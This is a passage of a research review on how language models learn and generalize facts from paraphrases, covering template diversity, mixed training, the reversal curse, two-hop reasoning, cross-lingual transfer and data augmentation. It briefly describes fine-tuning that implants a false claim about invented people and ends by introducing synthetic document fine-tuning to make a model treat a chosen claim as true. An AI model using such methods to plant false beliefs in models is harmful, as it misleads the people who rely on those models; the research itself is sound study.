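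Repetition can still be harmful when a model learns a very large number of facts. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trains language models to produce a web page's address directly from a search query. In one experiment, a 600-million-parameter model learned query-address pairs covering 32 million addresses. After 16 exposures to each pair, it ranked the right address first for 67.4% of its training queries, compared with 64.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model after two exposures.

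The small model got worse with repetition on new queries about pages in the same collection. Its accuracy fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16, hardly better than the 13.7% it scored before training on any of these pairs. Spreading the exposures over different queries for the same page helped. Search queries aren't paraphrases of facts, but here too more copies improved performance on the trained wording and not on others.

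### How many wordings a fact needs

Every new wording takes up a training step that could have repeated an old one. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied this trade-off with transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. Each of their 100 facts is a pair of arbitrary tokens. They use ten templates in place of wordings, and each template generates random filler with two slots for a pair. Templates can differ in the pattern of the filler, the position of the slots, or both.

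Behnia and colleagues varied how many of the ten templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping its total exposures about the same. They tested the model by giving it the first token of a pair inside a template that had never contained that fact and checking whether it produced the second.

After 3,000 training steps, an intermediate number of templates worked best. Models trained on many templates learned the facts more slowly, even in the templates they had trained on, but had caught up by 16,000 steps. With only one or two templates per fact, more training usually didn't help, and the models still failed in new templates despite nearly perfect recall in the old ones. When the slots were in the same place in every template, however, low diversity only delayed learning.

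These results suggest testing a model trained on paraphrases with both the trained wordings and new ones. If it fails on both, it probably needs more training steps. If it fails only on the new ones, it probably needs to be trained on more wordings, and more steps may not help.

The experiments also bear on why low diversity is so hard to recover from. A model that works in every template would reach the lowest possible training loss at every level of diversity, but diversity affects whether training produces such a model. When Behnia and colleagues trained a model on nine templates per fact and then continued with one per fact, its performance in new templates declined. Similarly, later training on uniform data damaged what Qwen3 had gained from earlier training.

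They traced the slow learning at high diversity to the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token. When they copied this layer from a well-trained model and froze it, the new model learned facts with many templates at least as quickly as facts with fewer.

The number of templates can't be converted into a number of paraphrases, because the filler uses only three different tokens and real sentences vary in many more ways. Results with real language don't agree on a number either. Five biographies per person were enough for nearly perfect recall, and 24 examples per fact nearly closed the gap between stating a fact and using it, but neither study looked for the minimum its test required. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* cites the five biographies as sufficient but uses hundreds of documents per entity to better match how facts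 appear in natural text.

A single wording can be enough if the question resembles it. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) stores personal facts in a lookup table inside a small language model, where entries are found from the last few tokens of the text. Li tested four facts with five phrasings each. When Li stored each fact under only one phrasing, the model's top prediction was correct for all four trained phrasings and 6 of the 16 new ones.

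The new phrasings that worked all ended like the trained one. A model that had stored a name after "My doctor's name is Dr." also gave it after "My GP is Dr." But a similar ending wasn't always enough, and "My preferred spice is" failed after training on "My favorite spice is". Storing the fact under all five phrasings raised accuracy to 100%, but it took five times the resources and left no new phrasing to test. The table is designed to depend on the final words, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. They mainly illustrate an extreme case of storing a fact under its wording.

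The kind of variation may matter more than the amount. Jang and colleagues tested whether models could complete list entries such as "- Capital of X:" for facts they had learned only as statements. Models completed 38.1% of the entries correctly when 5% of the target facts, all excluded from the test, also appeared in forms that request the answer. They completed 0.3% correctly when that 5% appeared as reworded statements instead.

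## When a fact generalizes without paraphrases of its own

The models that Jang and colleagues trained could complete list entries about facts they had learned only as statements, provided that a few other facts appeared in forms that request the answer. This suggests that a model can use a fact without seeing paraphrases of it. Allen-Zhu and Li write that knowledge "must be sufficiently augmented" in pretraining before a model can reliably extract it, and Berglund and colleagues call paraphrasing "necessary" in their setup. But both papers also include experiments in which a model recalled facts that had no paraphrases of their own, and later studies have added more. Whether a model can recall such facts depends on what takes the place of the paraphrases.

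### Questions about other people

In mixed training, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network from random weights on the biographies of all 100,000 people together with questions and answers about half of them, then asked it about the other half. With one template biography per person, it answered 86.6% of these questions correctly, compared with 9.7% when it was trained on the questions only after the biographies. With one Llama-written biography per person, the figures were 77.7% and 10.0%.

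Each training sequence contained either only biographies or only questions, so the network could never copy an answer from a biography in the same sequence. Questions made up 80% of the training tokens, so the network processed each biography only about 108 times (calculated from the number and length of the sequences), compared with about 540 times when it trained on biographies alone. The facts still became far easier to retrieve.

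To see how this happened, Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the network's accuracy on biographies and questions separately for each half of the people. Its accuracy on questions about the first half rose quickly, followed by its accuracy on their biographies. Its accuracy on the other half's biographies took much longer to catch up, and the network began to answer questions about those people only after that.

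The network therefore seems to learn facts about the first half from the questions, then connect them to the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a student who prepares for a test with past exam questions and looks up the answers in the textbook. They consider this abnormal because people usually read the textbook first. Consistent with this account, a larger share of questions in the training data improved accuracy on the held-out people, especially when the biographies varied little. Ordinary pretraining data contain far fewer questions than this experiment did. Allen-Zhu and Li note that only 2% of Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

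The held-out people had no paraphrases, but the facts about everyone else appeared in two forms, a biography and a question. The question is an especially useful second form because it gives only the person's name before the answer, so the model can't use other facts as a shortcut. Once training included questions, adding more versions of the biographies made little difference, which suggests that the questions already provided the same benefit.

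### Varied text about other people

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewording some people's biographies can help a network answer questions about other people. They gave 100,000 people one template biography each, with the sentences in a random order. Another 100,000 people, called celebrities, had five reworded and reordered biographies each. After pretraining the network on both groups, they fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the first group. Accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. When Llama wrote the biographies, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

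The text about the tested people was identical with and without the celebrities. The questions about celebrities didn't cause the improvement either, since fine-tuning on questions about half of the people with one biography and testing on the rest gave nearly the same result. The improvement must therefore come from pretraining. The probes support this, because adding the celebrities made facts about the other people readable earlier in their biographies and more often readable from the name alone.

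A likely explanation is that the celebrities' biographies teach the network to go from a name to each fact. It may then be easier to store everyone else's facts this way than to memorize a separate chain of facts for each person. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this directly, but they found that the benefit depends on the format of the biographies. It was smaller when the other people's biographies had a fixed order and the celebrities' didn't, and when only the other people's biographies repeated the full name. When both groups had Llama-written biographies with full names throughout, accuracy reached 82.2%.

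General text didn't have the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with WikiBook, a 16-gigabyte collection of Wikipedia articles and books. Half of the training sequences came from WikiBook and half from Llama-written biographies, one per person. The network's English improved, but it still did poorly on questions about the people. Wikipedia and books also describe many people more than once, though rarely in short texts that cover the same six facts. Variety elsewhere in the training data apparently helps only when it involves similar facts in a similar format.

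O'Neill and colleagues' results with Qwen3 look like the same effect in a pretrained model. In their experiments, though, the model learned the fact first, and varied examples of other facts then helped it retain that fact.

### Stating a task without acting on it

The chatbot study's experiment on source reliability used no paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different tasks for each chatbot. For 40 of them, the training data also included a description with no source, which matched one of the two. The researchers call these unsourced descriptions demonstrations, although the descriptions only state the task. The researchers then asked the model to name the tasks of the other 20 chatbots.

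| Unsourced descriptions that match TechNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The results are averages over five fine-tuning runs. In the 75% condition, ten of the 40 unsourced descriptions contradicted TechNews, yet the model still gave the TechNews answer 92% of the time. It had learned to prefer the more reliable source, not just to match the proportions in the training data. In the last row neither source is more reliable, so we expect about half the answers to match TechNews.

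To answer, the model had to recall what TechNews had written about a chatbot when the prompt didn't mention TechNews. Training on the 40 other chatbots had prepared it for this, because each appeared both with and without a source. So again the tested facts had no paraphrases, but similar facts also appeared in the form used in the test.

This didn't carry over to acting on a description. In the main chatbot experiment, accuracy stayed at about zero with demonstrations but no paraphrases. Berglund and colleagues also tried asking the model to behave as the more reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive. Acting on a fact is probably harder to learn from other examples than stating it. But the main experiment had demonstrations for only three chatbots, not 40, so the smaller number of examples could also explain some of the difference.

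### Memorizing first and adding the meaning later

Training the biography networks on questions after they had memorized the text didn't work. Wu, Das and colleagues made the same sequence work in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) by changing what the model memorizes. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author. In the first phase, the model repeats each fact in a form like "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X is a new token with no meaning, and each relation has its own token. In the second phase, the model trains on some of the same facts in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with the loss applied only to the answer.

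Wu and colleagues ran the first phase on Qwen2.5-1.5B for 20 passes. The model then correctly answered 36% of the test questions, which used ten new wordings for each relation. The second phase was a single pass over 50 facts per relation, using only one wording. Accuracy on the facts left out of this phase was then 76%. All eight models tested, with between one and about 15 billion parameters, improved substantially after the second phase.

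More repetition in the first phase led to better generalization. For the facts about authors, final accuracy in new wordings was 35% after three passes, 89% after six and 98% after ten. The second phase didn't need 50 facts. After 20 passes in the first phase, eight passes over one fact in one wording were enough for 76% accuracy in new wordings.

Wu and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model on the natural-language prompts from the beginning. With one wording and the same number of training tokens, their method was far more accurate. With ten wordings, both methods reached about 90%, but theirs needed only half the tokens. The natural prompts are typically 20 times as long as the single token X, so ordinary fine-tuning makes fewer passes over each fact with the same number of tokens. The one-wording comparison is therefore good evidence that the two-phase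 method is efficient, but it doesn't show whether ordinary fine-tuning would catch up with more training.

The method depended on the meaningless token. When Wu and colleagues left it out and had the model memorize only pairs of names, the second phase didn't improve performance on new wordings. When they replaced the token with an ordinary phrase, the model's accuracy on new wordings fell noticeably during the second phase. This limits the method's use on existing models, because nearly everything they have memorized was in ordinary phrases.

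One possible reason the token worked when the biographies didn't is that "Gene Finley X Cody Ross" contains no other facts about Gene Finley, so the model has to predict the answer from the name. Another possible reason is that Qwen can already recognize many ways of asking about someone's mother, so it only needs to learn that X means "mother", and one example can be enough for that. Wu and colleagues measured how similar the model's hidden state after "Gene Finley X" was to its hidden state after a newly worded question about his mother. On average across the relations, the similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71 in the second phase, while the similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50.

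The new meaning carried over to other languages. After a second training phase in English, the model could answer questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, as long as the names stayed in their English form. When Wu and colleagues translated the names too, the model could no longer recall the facts. The facts were evidently tied to the exact names it had memorized.

The scoring makes these results look somewhat better than they are, because an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it. In a check with five random seeds, the model produced the right name in 71% of its answers to reworded questions. It also did so for 26% of unrelated prompts, which contained the subject's name followed by small talk about the weather or the weekend. Some of the correct answers may come from a tendency to write the memorized name whenever the subject appears. The difference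 between the two figures is too large for this to explain the whole effect.

A memorized fact can also acquire a false meaning in this way. Wu and colleagues had a model memorize 100 pairs of the form "A is the mother of B", then fine-tuned it on statements that A is abusing B for 50 of those pairs. The model then made the same claim about the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original question correctly.

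### Inferences learned from other subjects

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied how models extend patterns in their training data to new subjects. Suppose the data state that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. A model trained on enough examples like Alice's may infer that Raul speaks French, even though no training text mentions his language. If the data instead state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model may infer that Raul codes in Java.

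Huang and colleagues tested this with invented people and five models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each experiment used five pairs, such as five cities and their languages. The training data gave a city for every person but a language for only 20% of them. The researchers ranked ten possible answers (the five cities and five languages) by the probability the model gave them, with the most likely at rank 0. The table shows the average rank of the expected answer for the other 80%.

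| Model | City and its language | City and a wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

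The first column is close to perfect, but the models had already learned that people in Paris usually speak French. The other four columns use arbitrary or wrong pairings, so they are better evidence that the models learned from the other people in the data. A model that had learned the type of answer but guessed among the five options would average a rank of 2. The models did better than this in 17 of the 20 cases, though sometimes only slightly. Huang and colleagues report that as few as four examples per pair could be enough.

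They also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a network with a single attention layer. The network scores each possible answer using a matrix of weights $W$. In a real transformer, this matrix is the product of two others that training adjusts separately:

$$W = W_O W_V^\top$$

Researchers often simplify the mathematics by training $W$ directly. The two versions can represent the same functions, but training produces different solutions. Training $W$ directly tends to produce the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The training data can be fitted without linking Raul to any particular language, so this solution favours none of them.

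When the network trains the two matrices separately, it tends to minimise the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of the product's singular values. This favours reusing a few patterns for many subjects. Treating Raul like the other people who live in Paris adds less to the norm than learning a separate pattern for him, so the network also links him to French.

Let $m_{\text{train}}$ be the number of people in each city whose language appears in the training data, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number whose language doesn't. Huang and colleagues prove that for someone like Raul, the score of the expected answer exceeds every other score by at least

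$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right\}$$

on a scale where the gap is at least 1 for every fact in the training data. With four people of the first kind and 16 of the second, the gap for Raul is at least 0.5. With $W$ trained directly, there is no gap between French and the other languages. In a small simulation with 20 pairs, both networks fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing answers.

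The result applies to any consistent pairing in the training data, whether it reflects a real connection or a coincidence, so it covers Java as well as French. Its assumptions are also restrictive, since the proof uses a one-layer network and fixes the attention given to each word.

The same mathematics might explain mixed training. If we replace "lives in" with a biography sentence and "speaks" with a question, some people appear in both forms and others only in the first, just as in Huang and colleagues' data. A network that reuses patterns would extend the link between the two forms to everyone. This is only an analogy, because real biographies contain other facts that can serve as shortcuts. The proof also assumes that the network trains on everything together, so it doesn't apply when the questions are added later.

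### Varying the hidden states instead of the text

Another approach keeps the single wording but varies how the model processes it. *Latent Paraphrasing* (2024), by Kang, Hwang and colleagues, introduces LaPael, a method that adds noise to the hidden states in a model's early layers during fine-tuning, so that they differ slightly each time the model processes the same sentence. A small trained component adjusts the noise to each sentence to preserve its meaning.

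Models fine-tuned with LaPael answered questions about new facts better than models fine-tuned normally or with simpler noise. Adding text paraphrases improved the results, so the noise doesn't fully replace them. The component that produces the noise is itself trained on text paraphrases, but it can then be reused for new facts without paraphrasing each one.

### What still has to vary

Paraphrases are not a precondition for every individual fact. The people in the mixed-training test had one biography each, and Wu and colleagues' model learned most of its facts in a single artificial form. In all of these experiments, however, some other part of the training supplied a second form: a question, another biography, a description without its source, or a paraphrase used to train the noise in LaPael. The model then extended what it had learned from those examples to facts that had only one form.

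Qwen came closest to being an exception, scoring 36% after memorizing facts with the meaningless token and before training on any questions. But unlike the biography networks, Qwen had already learned from a huge variety of text in pretraining, and the lenient scoring may account for part of this figure.

How much variation a model needs in other facts depends on what it has already learned. Seeing one fact in a second form was enough for a pretrained model that had memorized a very simple pattern, whereas the mixed-training result came from a network trained on questions about 50,000 people. The WikiBook experiment suggests that both the number and the form of the examples matter. Varying only some of thousands of similar facts might therefore be enough for good recall of them all, as long as the rest have the same format.

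This applies mainly to recall. Huang and colleagues' models went beyond stating what they had read, but only by extending a pattern that the training data had shown for other people. None of these experiments produced a model that could reliably act on a description that had no paraphrases, which a model would need to do to answer in German on behalf of Pangolin.

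## What paraphrases do not supply

Even when a model has learned a fact from dozens of wordings, it can't draw every conclusion that follows from that fact. It may be unable to reverse the fact, combine or compare it with another fact, or state it in a different language. More paraphrases of the same kind don't solve these problems. Written reasoning solves some of them, and adding the missing inferences to the training data is a more general remedy.

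### Reversing a fact

Seven of the eight researchers who ran the chatbot study later investigated why their fine-tuned model could not name the mayor of Icardsville. In *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023), they used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order as the original. They fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on these sentences and tested it in both directions with new prompts.

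| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, Berglund and colleagues detected no learning. They compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one in 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. No run showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the right name was slightly less likely on average than the random one.

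Examples about other people didn't help either. The training data included 30 more celebrities described in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that facts can appear either way round. Thirty may be too few, but a second experiment used 1,000 examples. The researchers trained Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions, each to answer a particular question with a particular answer. For 1,000 of them, the data also contained the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100 questions, the models scored over 80% if the instruction put the question first and below 7% if it put the answer first.

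The training objective may explain this. All 30 paraphrases about Daphne Barrington train $P(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$, but the reverse question depends on $P(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on text that puts the name first may add information about the film to the model's representation of Daphne, without adding information about Daphne to its representation of the film. A paraphrase that swaps the order, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", supplies the reversed fact but doesn't teach the model to reverse facts.

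The biography networks had the same problem. Allen-Zhu and Li gave them some or all of a person's six attributes and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero with every kind of variation, even in mixed training, which had worked well for ordinary questions. Accuracy improved only when the biographies stated some attributes before first mentioning the name.

Repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help, even though the name then follows other facts about the person in every sentence except the first. This is probably because the network could copy the name from the previous sentence instead of learning to infer it from the facts.

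Later researchers changed the training method. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping units such as names intact. With the same total computation as standard training, the models did far better on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. So the curse is avoidable, although ordinary next-token training tends to produce it.

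Commercial models showed a similar asymmetry. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, GPT-4 predicted the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* with 65.9% accuracy and the preceding one with 0.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in its training data, so these results are weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts.

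Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the reversal curse in 2025 with the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ordinary fine-tuning gave results somewhat above chance when the reversed fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. For example, training data that contains "birds include eagles" may also contain "eagles have wings", which gives the model another way to infer that eagles are birds. Real documents contain many such connections, which may make the curse harder to detect for well-known subjects.

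### Combining two facts

The best model in the chatbot study scored 9% on its two-hop test. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) reports a larger test with simpler facts. It used 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked two-hop questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The facts appeared in the training data as questions and answers, with 30 paraphrases of each. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the reasoning written out. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts.

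The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the individual facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning (chain of thought). When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models, Llama and Qwen, also assigned the correct answers no higher probability than answers shuffled among the questions. The paraphrases made the facts easy to recall, but neither they nor 450 examples of direct answers taught the models to combine facts without writing out their reasoning.

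One possible obstacle is the order in which the network stores the facts. To answer in a single pass, the network has to find Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into the layers above, but direct answers remained close to chance. This isn't very surprising, because if storage order were the only problem, about half the pairs would already be in the right order by luck. Adding a loss term that rewarded the network for identifying Hay partway through also failed.

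Direct answers improved when both facts appeared in the same training document, but "Showing" then comes after "Russ", so the model may simply learn to predict one from the other. Accuracy was also above zero when the researchers gave a model without fine-tuning both facts in its prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

Models have had some success combining a new fact with one from pretraining, as in the composition questions about Zorvathine. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small sets of facts, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and asked about Scala's creator or release year without naming the language. The model answered about 20% of these questions directly. It had learned only about 65% of the required pretraining facts, so it answered roughly 30% of the questions for which it had the necessary knowledge.

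Each of those new facts appeared in only one wording, repeated over 20 training passes. In preliminary tests, Balesni and colleagues found that paraphrasing didn't explain the difference between these results and the failure with two invented facts. So paraphrases aren't strictly necessary for this kind of inference, and they aren't sufficient when both facts are new.

### Facts as outputs and inputs

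Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on "Russ is married to Hay" makes the model represent Hay in a form suited to writing the name, but looking up where Hay was born requires the form it uses when reading the name. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar explanation by replacing existing facts in three models. Shi trained the models on one statement and six paraphrases of each altered fact, then asked two-hop questions that depended on the new facts. For example, a model might learn that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then have to name the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, but their direct answers to the two-hop questions were much less accurate.

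| Model | Original facts, no fine-tuning | Paraphrases | Paraphrases and practice questions | Paraphrases and Shi's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |

The first column shows how well each model combined facts it already knew. The practice questions barely changed the scores. They come from CaKE, an earlier method in which another language model writes reasoning exercises about each new fact.

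Shi then looked at the hidden state after a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. In Qwen2.5, fine-tuning had not brought this hidden state any closer to the original model's hidden state for "Japan". When Shi replaced the first hidden state with the second, without changing the weights, Qwen2.5's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from at most 28% to about 54%. The model could therefore perform the second step when given the country in the right form.

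The extra loss trains the model to produce that form itself:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state after the description of the country and $e$ is the original model's hidden state after "This is about Japan", both from the same layer. A further term keeps the model's representations of other people's countries unchanged. The training data contains no two-hop questions, so the improvement can't come from practising them.

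These results support the explanation, but only for chains that pass through something the model already knows. The model had a representation of Japan before fine-tuning, whereas Hay appears only in the fine-tuning data. Shi's method may therefore not help the model combine two invented facts.

Newer models are not obviously better at combining freshly learned facts, since Qwen3-8B scored the same 30% as the two older models. Balesni and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-4.5, two-hop questions about real people, places and works. Written reasoning still helped with these real facts, but its advantage may be shrinking as models grow. Some models may have memorized the answers in pretraining, so a smaller advantage wouldn't prove that larger models combine facts more easily.

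### Comparing and classifying

Some inferences need only one learned fact and a simple operation, such as deciding whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such inferences in networks trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person. The networks could give nearly every birth date and 98% of majors, so poor recall could not explain failures on these inferences.

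Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the networks on questions about up to half of the people and tested them on the other half. Some questions were about birth months. For others, they assigned each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music. The networks had to learn these scores from the training questions, then identify whose major was luckier or calculate the difference. In some runs, half the training examples included the relevant facts before the answer, as in "Communications; Music. -71."

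The table shows accuracy after training on questions about 50,000 people.

| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | Direct answer after training that included written facts | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| What is the difference in luckiness? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

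When the networks wrote the majors first, they ranked them almost perfectly, so they had learned the luckiness scores. Without that step, they did little better than guessing. In a version of the experiment with larger networks and more people, accuracy at ranking majors stayed close to chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

Birth months were easier, but a network trained on questions about 10,000 people still scored only 75.9% when classifying them as odd or even, although there are only 12 months to sort. The networks can evidently learn to classify a small set of values directly, but they need far more training than the task should require.

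Better recall wouldn't solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li also started from networks already fine-tuned to answer plain questions about the facts, and this made little difference. Training with the facts written out didn't improve direct answers either.

The explanation for the two-hop failures may apply here too. If a major becomes available only in the network's last layers, too few layers remain to look up its luckiness and compare it with another. When the model writes the major down, the major passes through all the layers again. The earlier probes can't confirm this explanation because they read only the last layer.

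GPT-4 showed the same weakness in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests. It could state celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but when asked to say directly which of two born between 1900 and 1950 was older, it was right only 71.1% of the time. For births between 1900 and 1910, accuracy fell to 52.3%. Writing out the dates first corrected the errors. GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on similar examples in May 2024, but later models that reason in writing before they answer can write out the dates without a special prompt.

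Written reasoning is much less useful for reversals, because the model has no obvious first step from a description to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li found one exception, in which GPT-4 could find the verse before a given Bible verse by writing down its number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so the model has learned the link in both directions.

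### Learning a fact in another language

Some of the invented facts in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* had hundreds of varied documents in each language, so any failure to transfer those facts between languages was not due to a lack of paraphrases. The researchers pretrained models from random weights on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

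To compare the value of a document in each language, they fitted a linear equation:

$$\text{accuracy in English} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{En}} N_{\text{En}} + \beta_{\text{Ar}} N_{\text{Ar}}$$

where $N_{\text{En}}$ and $N_{\text{Ar}}$ are the numbers of English and Arabic exposures. The ratio $\beta_{\text{Ar}} / \beta_{\text{En}}$ measures how much an Arabic document helps with English questions, compared with an English document. The researchers calculated the same ratio for Arabic questions and averaged the two.

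For a model with 360 million parameters, the result was 0.9%, meaning that roughly 110 documents in one language gave the same benefit as a single document in the other. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic.

Arabic and English differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained models on English and a copy of English in which every token had a different number. The two "languages" had the same words and grammar but no tokens in common. The next table shows the effect of changing how much the languages shared. All the models have 360 million parameters, and the small negative values are probably noise.

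| Training languages | Value of a document in the other language |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and a copy with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, with half of each token's input representation shared | 82.7% |
| The same, with identical representations only at the start of training | 78.6% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English translations | 12.6% |
| The same, with the translations shuffled | 3.0% |

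Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent almost all transfer, even between identical languages. Sharing tokens helps mainly when they have the same meaning, since shuffling the translations removed most of the benefit. Even with correct translations, a foreign document was worth only about an eighth of a native one. Differences in grammar and errors in the word-for-word dictionary may explain some of the remaining gap.

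This may help explain why Qwen could recall its memorized facts in other languages only when the invented names kept their English form and therefore the same tokens. However, the new experiments studied pretraining and used far less text than commercial developers do, so the exact percentages may not apply to fine-tuning commercial models.

### Adding inferences to the training data

Models often make these inferences easily when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning. They gave a language model the training facts, asked it what followed from them, and added its answers to the training data. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the enlarged dataset.

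They augmented the data locally, from single sentences, and globally, from each document together with the others, and tested the method on four main datasets.

| Dataset | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | Descriptions from the reversal study | Choose the right name for a description |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choose the correct reversed comparison |
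| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choose the conclusion that follows |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, with nonsense words for real things and properties | Recognize rewordings, reversals, syllogisms and facts about little-described categories |

On the celebrity test, the model scored close to zero after ordinary fine-tuning, even though it had only four names to choose from. It consistently chose wrong names that it had learned to produce in training. The model got nearly everything right with the whole dataset in its prompt, and did similarly well after fine-tuning with added inferences.

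The added inferences also produced strong gains on the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms. On the encyclopedia, they improved even the recognition of reworded facts, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the original model did with the documents in its prompt. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training data gave only the larger category they belonged to, and these remained difficult with every method.

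Fine-tuning also worked better when each new sentence was a separate training example. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a statement and its rewording appear in the same example, the model can predict the second from the first, so it learns less from the second.

The main objection to this method is that the fine-tuned model no longer has to make the inference being tested. The prompt for local augmentation shows that "zax are shorter than trillips" follows from "trillips are taller than zax", which encourages the generating model to write reversals. The fine-tuned model then only has to recall them.

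Lampinen and colleagues similarly describe the method as using extra computation during training to make explicit the information that was already implicit in the data. That may be enough for a developer who knows which questions users will ask. The method is harder to apply to open-ended use, because even 1,000 facts form almost 500,000 pairs. Most pairs have no interesting connection, but the generating model has to find the ones that do.

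Shi's comparison suggests that the objection matters in practice. Adding CaKE's practice questions raised accuracy on a standard set of multi-step questions by 4 to 7 percentage points, but all the improvement came from questions whose answers already appeared in the training text. When the new fact was only an intermediate step, as in the question about the head of state, adding the practice questions did not improve accuracy over paraphrases alone.

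This doesn't rule out some generalization in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, which used different data and a different way of generating inferences. One could test for it directly by removing every statement equivalent to a test answer from the added data, then checking whether the remaining inferences still improve the score.

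## From paraphrases to varied synthetic documents

Lampinen and colleagues added inferences to the training data, which supplied conclusions that paraphrases leave out. Synthetic document fine-tuning goes further by training a model on thousands of generated documents of different kinds, such as news articles, textbook passages and museum labels, that all treat a chosen claim as true. Some state the claim outright, and others assume it while discussing something else.

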